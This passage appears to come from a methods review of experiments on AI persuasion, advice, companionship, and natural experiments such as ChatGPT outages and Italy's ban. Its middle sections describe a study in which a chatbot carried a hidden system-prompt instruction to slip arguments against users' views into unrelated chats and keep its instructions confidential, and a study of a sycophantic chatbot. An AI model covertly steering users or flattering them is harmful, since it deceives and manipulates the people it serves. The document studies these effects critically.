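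In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to them increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is imprecise. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and they may do better in person.

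Because participants were deciding whether to donate real money, the effect is harder to dismiss as politeness. Politeness could still explain it, though, since pleasing the researchers cost a participant at most £1, which the study had just given them. The charity received the first donations, but when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

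### Receiving a message and accepting it

All of these experiments guarantee that people hear the argument. Chen and colleagues built their framework on an idea from the political scientist John Zaller, that a message changes someone's mind only if the person first receives it and then accepts it. For a campaign, the average effect on everyone it targets is:

effect per person targeted = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

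The average effect of sending a message is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on those recipients. This is the Wald ratio rearranged, with the share as the first stage. A survey experiment measures only the effect on recipients.

To estimate what share of people would accept an invitation to talk to a chatbot, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms. When the ad offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it, or about 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their experiment, where support for lower college fees was still about 5 points higher after five weeks. Multiplying that effect by the share of people who responded gives an average increase of 0.044 points per person who saw the ad.

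The researchers compared the chatbot ad with YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. Almost everyone shown these ads receives the message, but viewers are less attentive than participants in a paid study. They asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would remain with these ads, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. That gives an estimated effect of 0.05 points per viewer, almost the same as for the chatbot ad.

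The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the effect on that person:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a $1 offer on Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

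The $48 to $75 that Simon cites comes from these estimates. They depend heavily on the researchers' choice to cut the video's effect by 99 percent and leave the chatbot's unchanged. The median expert expected 14 percent of the video's effect to remain. At that rate, an ad would persuade a voter for about $7. If chatbots kept only half of their experimental effect, even the cheapest conversations would cost about $96 per persuaded voter.

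Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active US users, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The researchers estimated that showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

Newer models make the conversation more persuasive, but they don't make people more likely to answer the invitation. The chatbots in the 2025 framework study were about as persuasive as videos, while those in the 2026 comparison were 1.5 times as persuasive on immigration. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third.

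Multiplying two averages can also mislead if the people who receive a message differ from those who don't. Velez and colleagues suggest that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

Suppose half of all voters are engaged, and 20 percent of them discuss an issue with a chatbot. A conversation would move any voter in this half by 2 points. Only 2 percent of the other half discuss the issue with a chatbot, but a conversation would move any of them by 10 points. An experiment that assigned everyone a conversation would find an average effect of 6 points. Multiplying this by the 11 percent of voters who actually have the conversation gives 0.66 points, more than twice the true average of 0.3 points across all voters.

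## Experiments that follow everyday use for weeks

In everyday use, people choose what to talk about. They may never mention politics, and they can switch to another chatbot if one annoys them. To measure persuasion under these conditions, researchers have to randomize how an assistant behaves and then let people use it for whatever they like.

Velez and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026 with a chatbot they built. They wanted to test the fear that a company could quietly steer its users through the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

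### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

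The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

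The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then explain what UBI was and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. A supporter of UBI who asked how automation might affect their job could get an ordinary answer, followed by a brief argument against paying everyone a basic income.

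In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI, chatted with a survey chatbot, and answered the questions again. It argued about UBI with the single-conversation group and talked about autumn with everyone else. The answers before this chat show the effect of the eight weeks, and those after it show the effect of the single conversation. About 81 percent of each group took the survey, so dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

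### One-tenth of the effect

All the effects below are in the direction that the chatbot argued, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

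For the hypothetical vote, Velez and colleagues counted supporters of the payment as voting yes and everyone else, including neutral people, as voting no.

The effect of the hidden arguments was barely distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale and indistinguishable from zero on the vote. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no clear sign of one building up.

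### Dividing by exposure

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same level of exposure without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. Even so, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned UBI, so the hidden arguments could not have worked on them.

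Because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, the assignment can serve as an instrument for exposure. They counted someone as exposed if the chatbot had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation. Being in the stealth group raised the share of exposed people by 51 percentage points, so the Wald ratio is:

0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

This is the average effect among compliers, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.14. Fewer than 1 percent of people in the other groups heard such an argument, so there were practically no always-takers. The compliers are therefore almost exactly the people in the stealth group who heard the chatbot's argument. The researchers can identify them from the logs, which is rarely possible in instrumental-variable studies.

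Rare exposure explains only part of the weak result. If it were the only reason, the people who were exposed would have moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as in the open conversation, and the effect on the whole stealth group would have been 0.36 times the ratio of 0.51, or about 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Rare exposure roughly halved the effect, but the open conversation was still about five times as effective as the hidden arguments were among people who encountered them.

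The true effect on exposed people may be even smaller than 0.07, because the calculation treats people as unexposed if they heard the chatbot mention UBI without clearly taking its assigned side. If those mentions moved anyone toward that side, the calculation overstates the effect of the clearer arguments. The Fox News study had the same problem with people who watched for only ten minutes.

### Why the exposed people moved so little

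A passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a debate. In conversations where the hidden instruction took effect, the sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The timing of the survey also favored the open conversation, because people answered right after it but might have heard a hidden argument weeks earlier. In the single-conversation experiments described above, 36 to 57 percent of the change in political attitudes remained after four or five weeks. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded at that rate, it would be between 0.13 and 0.21 a month later. That is still two to three times the complier effect, so fading probably explains much, but not all, of the difference.

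Velez and colleagues looked at people who, within 24 hours of the final survey, had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to mention UBI. The complier effect among them was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This fits with the effect fading over time, but the researchers caution against a causal reading because these people selected themselves by what they talked about. A second survey four weeks later would have helped, but the researchers canceled it because the first effect was so small.

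Some of the 0.36 may also come from people guessing what the study was for. The hidden arguments gave them much less of a hint, so the real difference in persuasion could be smaller than the measured one.

Repeated exposure did not appear to make up for the weakness of each remark. To test this, the researchers took each person's conversations from before the eight weeks, replayed them with the hidden instruction switched on, and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. They used old conversations because the treatment could not have influenced them. The third of people with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded.

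However, the experiment was probably too small to find such a pattern. The average person in the stealth group had 1.2 persuasive conversations, so an overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations works out at roughly 0.03 per conversation. If each conversation added that much, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third. Even for the whole sample, the margin of error was slightly larger than that. People who often talk about jobs and money may also have firmer views on UBI, which could hide an effect of more exposure.

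### What the users noticed

Even these brief remarks changed how people saw the chatbot. Compared with the control group, the stealth group was 0.13 standard deviations more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 more likely to find it biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it and less willing to recommend it to a friend.

These effects are small, but each is at least three times the size of the effect on attitudes to UBI. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried to persuade its users covertly could lose some of them. But their evidence is what people said they would do. The stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did and did not send significantly fewer messages. However, the researchers paid people $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which could have kept dissatisfied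 users from leaving.

### Does effective persuasion have to be open?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to put off customers. But their main experiment compared an openly persuasive conversation about UBI with covert arguments made in passing, so it can't show whether openness or making UBI the main subject mattered more.

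A smaller test during the first four weeks helps separate the two. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of two instructions for whenever someone brought up social media: argue that it is good for mental health, or give a balanced account. They also told the chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the topic was the subject of the conversation, covert persuasion therefore had more than twice the complier effect found in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the issues were different and the researchers had not preregistered this test. It still suggests that covert persuasion is much more effective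 when the issue is the main topic, and that a chatbot can persuade people without disclosing that it is trying to.

A company could exploit this by leaving unrelated conversations alone and slanting its answers when users ask about an issue themselves. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations are a chatbot's best opportunities to influence users, but argue that they are rare. Only 0.7 percent of conversations on their platform during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections. That rarity limits the average effect across all users, but not necessarily the effect on those who ask.

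Other design choices in the study probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would usually be. The researchers chose UBI because most people have not thought about it much and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. Abortion, by comparison, came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations. They also paid people to talk to the chatbot and added features that steered them toward economics.

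But a determined company could do more than this chatbot did. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and a second AI model deleted some of the more awkward mentions of UBI before users saw them. The researchers did not specially train the chatbot to persuade, or test what would happen if it drew on biased sources. Most people used only the default model, DeepSeek V3.2. In an earlier test with a single conversation about UBI, it moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for the more advanced option, Claude Sonnet 5.

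Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. They knew they were in a study and had been told they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert to it than ordinary users.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that occasional asides about a policy have little effect over eight weeks, at least in a group like this. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of slanted answers to questions people choose to ask.

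### Following personal advice

Many people ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, and they may act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 UK adults. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies or interests instead. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

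This is a naive rate, because someone who complains of tiredness and is advised to go to bed earlier might have done so anyway. The control group does not show how often that happens, because its members also got advice from the chatbot, about hobbies, and 59.5 percent said they had followed it. The difference of 16 percentage points shows that people were more likely to report following advice about a problem than advice about a pastime, but not how many decisions the chatbot changed.

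Researchers could ask both the people who got advice and a control group about the same actions, such as whether they had gone to bed earlier or applied for a new job. If 50 percent of the people who got advice about sleep went to bed earlier, compared with 40 percent of similar people in the control group, the advice changed a net 10 percent of those decisions.

Luettgau and colleagues also randomly varied whether the chatbot had personal information about the user, such as their age and questionnaire answers. Giving the chatbot this information raised the share of users who said they had followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Because assignment was random, the information caused the increase, but the increase is in what people reported. Some may have misremembered what they did, or said yes because it seemed the right answer.

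The advice didn't make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 and indistinguishable from zero. The early gap was partly due to the hobby chat briefly cheering people up, so it does not show that advice from AI is worse than no conversation.

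People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements in well-being than people who had not. But the same was true of advice about hobbies, and people chose whether to follow the advice. Those already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

Researchers can avoid the problems of self-report by observing a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They preferred advice from an AI to advice from a person, but neither kind of advice changed the average donation. The AI wasn't told to argue for a larger or smaller donation, so it could have led some people to give more and others to give less without changing the average. The result still shows that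 people can like an assistant's advice without it measurably changing their behavior.

### Time that people choose to spend

A single conversation can't show what happens to people who use a chatbot every day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe the four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran alongside their analysis of ChatGPT logs. The 981 participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine combinations:

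- They communicated by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice.
- They discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

Fang and colleagues' main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever group they were in, had worse outcomes.

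The researchers did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so this part of the result is a correlation, like the one in the logs. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show how they would have felt without it.

Adjusting for usage time can distort even randomized comparisons. Phang and colleagues report that in this trial, voice was associated with better emotional well-being than text after they adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. If voice conversations take longer, the typical voice user might spend ten minutes a day and the typical text user five. Comparing people who all spent ten minutes would then match ordinary voice users with unusually heavy text users, who may have been lonelier from the start. That would make voice look better even if it had no effect. The intent-to-treat comparison avoids this problem because it compares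 everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of usage time.

Researchers can learn more about the effect of intensity by assigning people to different levels of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to adjust a model's internal workings so that a chatbot seeks a relationship more or less strongly, in steps, acting more like a friend or more like a tool. A month-long study that 2,028 people signed up for used this method to test repeated exposure.

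### Turning to AI instead of people

The 981-person trial did find that the assigned topic affected a different outcome. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Their preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the assigned conversations were personal. This is consistent with the null results for loneliness and time spent with others, because people can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without seeing their friends any less.

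In separate experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support more highly than a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. The AI was equally empathetic to both groups, according to an automated rating of its messages. An experiment that assigns everyone a chatbot averages over both groups, so it can underestimate how much regular users like the chatbot.

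Preferences can also depend on how a chatbot behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, affirming whatever the user thought, and another stayed neutral.

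People with the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people. Both groups talked to an AI, so the differences come from the sycophancy rather than from using a chatbot. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the two chatbots probably differed more than they would in everyday conversations.

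### Chatbots that remember

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, which could make them more influential over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered previous sessions, one given a profile based on a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

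Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more receptive to its advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure. But everyone in the study had repeated exposure, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The changes could partly reflect people getting used to the study and its daily questions. The analysis also leaves out the roughly 10 percent who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less.

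Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, and most comparisons between the groups showed no difference. Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. In a final task, participants had to suggest new uses for a household object, and the chatbot offered some ideas that were impossible. People who had used a personalized chatbot accepted no more of these impossible ideas than the others did. People whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted more of the plausible ideas, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

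After the first session, both personalized groups were less receptive to the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them already, but that can't be the full explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. It had the same instructions for personalizing its answers, and these may have made its advice less appealing.

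By the end of the week, people whose chatbot had no personal information and people whose chatbot had a memory had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as they were at the start. They ended the week about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable asking an expert than the group whose chatbot had no personal information. Five days is too short to tell whether such differences would last, or whether people would ask fewer friends and experts for help.

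## Outages, bans and staggered launches as natural experiments

The people in the experiments described so far knew researchers were studying them, and most were paid to take part. Natural experiments can show what people do when neither is true. Researchers have studied the effects of AI tools using hour-long ChatGPT outages, Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT, and one website's launch of an AI writing tool in some countries before others.

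Most of this research covers investors, financial analysts and programmers, because stock exchanges and code-sharing websites keep detailed records of what people do and when.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock market hours. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. Because trading follows a daily pattern, the study compares trading during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

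The data cover 2,340 stocks popular with retail investors, who are individuals trading their own money. During outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6 percent. The number of retail trades fell by 6.3 percent, from the usual 65 per stock every five minutes to about 61.

The fall in trading during ChatGPT outages is good evidence that some investors use ChatGPT when they trade, provided nothing else reduced trading at those times. Of the 21 outages, 11 were traced to causes such as database faults and power failures, which are unrelated to share prices. The causes of the other ten are unknown. If heavy use on a busy news day overloaded ChatGPT, trading would probably have been unusually high too, and the true effect would be larger than the measured 5.6 percent.

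Other problems could make the estimate too large. Everyone in the market loses ChatGPT at the same moment, so trading during an outage can only be compared with trading on earlier days, which may differ in other ways. One outage fell on the afternoon of December 26, 2024, when many people were on holiday, and its comparison days were in the run-up to Christmas. That outage accounts for about 6 percent of the total outage time. If the holiday cut trading that afternoon by a third, it would explain about 2 percentage points of the 5.6 percent.

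As a check, the study repeats the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. Retail volume was 2.4 percent lower during these false outages. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is more than 40 percent as large as the drop estimated for the real outages, so part of that drop may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

### Inferring beliefs from trades

He argues that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. He infers beliefs from trading because he has no direct measure of them. A buyer and a seller often disagree about what a stock is worth, so finance researchers treat unusually heavy trading as a sign of disagreement. Three measures based on this idea rose during ChatGPT outages.

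A measure of heavy trading rose while retail trading fell because two of the three measures subtract turnover across the whole market from retail turnover in the stock (turnover is the share of a company's stock that changes hands). Suppose retail turnover is usually 10 units and market turnover is 25, so the measure is −15. If retail turnover falls to 9.4 and market turnover to 23 during an outage, the measure rises to −13.6 without any sign that investors disagree more. An outage could produce this pattern if professional investors also rely on ChatGPT.

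The third measure compares retail trading in a stock with the amount that its price movements would predict. It also rose during outages, but prices moved less then, which would lower the prediction and so raise the measure.

Stock prices within an industry also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern explained 14.1 percent of the variation in five-minute price changes, compared with 20.8 percent on comparison days. This fits with ChatGPT giving many investors similar ideas about many stocks, but professional investors affect prices too, so the change may not come from retail investors. A second measure of how closely stocks follow the market and their industry also fell, but its fall during the false outages was more than half as large.

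The study found no measurable change in how one-sided retail investors' trading was during ChatGPT outages. If ChatGPT had led these investors to act as a herd, their buying and selling should have been more evenly balanced without it. The balance did swing slightly more from one five-minute period to the next during outages, which He interprets as a loss of coordination.

Records of what investors asked ChatGPT and what it told them, along with data on individual accounts, could settle some of these questions. The study has neither, so it cannot link anyone's use of ChatGPT to their trades. Some investors may also have switched to Claude or Gemini during outages, so the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT is probably smaller than the effect of losing all AI assistants. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a study that uses outages of all three assistants, which could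 help show how much switching matters.

### Informed trading or overreaction

An earlier study used some of the same outages and reached a more favorable conclusion. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume fell during outages, especially for companies that had just released news. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, and the decline appeared only after about 30 minutes, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the decline, roughly 10 percent in Chong's and roughly 6 percent in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

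Both studies found that prices became less volatile during outages and that each trade moved prices less. They explain this differently.

Cheng and colleagues see the weaker price reaction to trades during ChatGPT outages as a sign of less informed trading. When a well-informed investor buys, the price tends to rise because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. If ChatGPT helps investors understand company news, an outage leaves fewer informed traders in the market, so prices react less to each trade.

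He argues instead that ChatGPT leads many retail investors to overreact to the same signals. Without it, they go back to buying stocks that have recently fallen and selling those that have recently risen, which steadies prices.

Later price movements can help separate the two explanations. Suppose good news makes a $100 stock worth $102. If informed investors buy, the price rises to $102 and stays there. If investors overreact, it might rise to $103 and then fall back. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with ChatGPT made prices more informative in the long run. He found that prices tended to reverse in the days after heavy retail selling, and this pattern weakened during outages.

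The evidence for overreaction is fairly weak. No such reversal followed retail buying, and most of the differences between outages and normal days were only marginally significant. Over five days, the difference was larger for the false outages than for the real ones.

Both explanations could still be right about different investors. Chong reports that trading fell more among institutions, such as investment funds, than among retail investors. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 percent more per year than those that did not, after adjusting for risk, and used outages to support a causal interpretation. Other investment companies did not benefit significantly.

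The effect may also depend on how many people use the same tool. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI at first makes prices more accurate by spreading information, but makes them less accurate once too many investors share the same errors. The paper also found that price discovery was slower during outages, which, for the period studied, favors Cheng and colleagues' explanation.

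### Italy's ban and difference-in-differences

Outages usually end within hours, so they are of little use for measuring effects that take longer to appear. Italy had a longer interruption in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy until April 28. The order came without warning and concerned privacy, so it was unrelated to how much Italians were benefiting from ChatGPT.

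Researchers could also compare Italy with countries that kept access. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (Italy during ban − Italy before) − (France during ban − France before)

Suppose 20 percent of Italian programmers publish code on a typical day before the ban and 17 percent during it. In France, the share falls from 22 to 21 percent, perhaps because of Easter. The estimated effect is (17 − 20) − (21 − 22) = −2 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of Italy alone would have given −3.

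The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, the outcome in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in France, even if the two countries started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the ban, but they cannot confirm that they would have continued to do so without it. An event in only one country during the ban, such as Italy's public holiday on April 25, could break the assumption.

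Three papers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people share code and write it together. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at the first days of the ban. They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers for much longer.

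| Study | Programmers | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First days of the ban | Software releases fell by about 50% for two business days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days |
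| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Productivity fell by 6.4%, mainly among novices |

The 50 percent fall in the first version amounts to only 1.2 percentage points, because about 2.4 percent of programmers released software on a given day. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organization on their profile, and broader measures of their activity did not clearly change.

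The two later papers disagree about whether ChatGPT helps novices. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that inexperienced programmers lose time because they find ChatGPT's mistakes hard to spot. Bonabi and colleagues reply that four days is too short to judge, because software projects go through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. They may be right, but a longer period also gives other events more time to affect one country and not another. The papers also measure output differently, which may contribute to the disagreement.

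He also describes a study by Even-Tov and colleagues that used the ban with records from individual investment accounts, which the outage study lacked. During the ban, the holdings within each investor's portfolio became more closely correlated and portfolios became more volatile, but risk-adjusted returns did not change. ChatGPT may therefore have helped people to diversify. This is consistent with the claim that it makes different investors think alike, since each person could hold a more varied portfolio that is similar to everyone else's.

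### When people get around a ban

Some Italians could keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor rose after the ban. Programmers could also use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot.

This weakens the first stage and dilutes the estimated effect. Suppose 40 percent of programmers normally use ChatGPT and half of them continue through a VPN. The ban then lowers use by 20 percentage points instead of 40. If average output falls by 1 percent, the Wald ratio gives the effect on those who stopped using it:

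1 / 0.20 = 5 percent

If nobody had been able to get around the ban, and the effect on each user were the same, average output would have fallen by 2 percent. Because some users kept their access through VPNs, the estimated fall was only 1 percent. A researcher who wrongly assumed that all users had lost access would divide that 1 percent by 0.40, the share of people who were users, and get an effect of 2.5 percent per user, half the true figure of 5 percent.

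Measuring how many people stopped using ChatGPT corrects this, but the result still leaves out people who kept using it through a VPN. They were probably the programmers who depended on it most.

Getting around the ban can also violate the exclusion restriction. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that releases may have fallen because programmers spent time setting up VPNs instead of working. In that case, the drop in output would not measure how much ChatGPT normally contributes. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that VPNs and switching to other AI tools did not materially affect their results. Setup time should matter less over four weeks than over two days.

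*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the first stage, the ban's effect on AI use. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company, which reaches both groups, should not bias the comparison. The researchers used software that detects AI-generated text and found signs that the Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing, as we would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

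Detection software makes mistakes, so it gives only a rough measure of how many analysts stopped using AI. It also can't detect an analyst who asks ChatGPT to explain a company's accounts and then writes the report unaided. But analysts may have found the ban harder to get around than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, points out that many company networks restrict VPNs, while many programmers work independently.

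The ban also widened the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian stocks, a sign of a less efficient market. A study by He found that this gap narrowed in the US during ChatGPT outages. The countries and investors differ, and so does the length of the interruption. Losing ChatGPT for a month can reduce how much research analysts produce, while losing it for an hour mostly affects people trading at the time.

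### Change.org's writing tool

In 2023, the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. All users in the United States, Britain and Canada had access from October 2, eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used difference-in-differences to compare petitions from the first three countries with those from Australia.

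Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, from a baseline of 110, and made the vocabulary more varied. The reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. A standard measure of similarity between petitions also rose by 23 percent.

The petitions did not attract more support. The main outcome was the share of petitions that received at least one comment within 30 days, since only people who have signed are invited to comment. This share fell by 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The data rule out a large benefit but leave open whether the tool did harm. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

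These are intent-to-treat effects, because the researchers compared countries by access to the tool rather than by use of it. The researchers estimate that people used the tool to write over half of the petitions in countries that had it. If the share were exactly half, the Wald ratio would be −2.5 / 0.5, or −5 points for each petition written with the tool. This ratio assumes that the tool affected only the petitions written with it. The exclusion restriction would fail if readers noticed that many petitions sounded alike and began to distrust all of them.

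The comparison also depends heavily on Australia, which held a national referendum on October 14, 2023. The referendum could have changed both the petitions people wrote there and how much attention they got. The researchers also left out the 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users. That gap between the "before" and "after" periods gave the countries more time to diverge. Adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave similar results, which makes it less likely that events in Australia alone explain the findings.

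Corpus and colleagues also looked at people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second, the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. This is weak evidence that the tool did harm, because second petitions generally did worse, and the odds of getting a comment fell even further among people who had the tool both times.

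Poor writing does not seem to explain the lack of success, since independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool 0.86 standard deviations more persuasive than earlier ones. The researchers suggest that people may feel less attached to a petition they did not write and so share it less. As with AI campaign messages, a more persuasive petition has little effect if few people see it.

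### Visits from ChatGPT to one website

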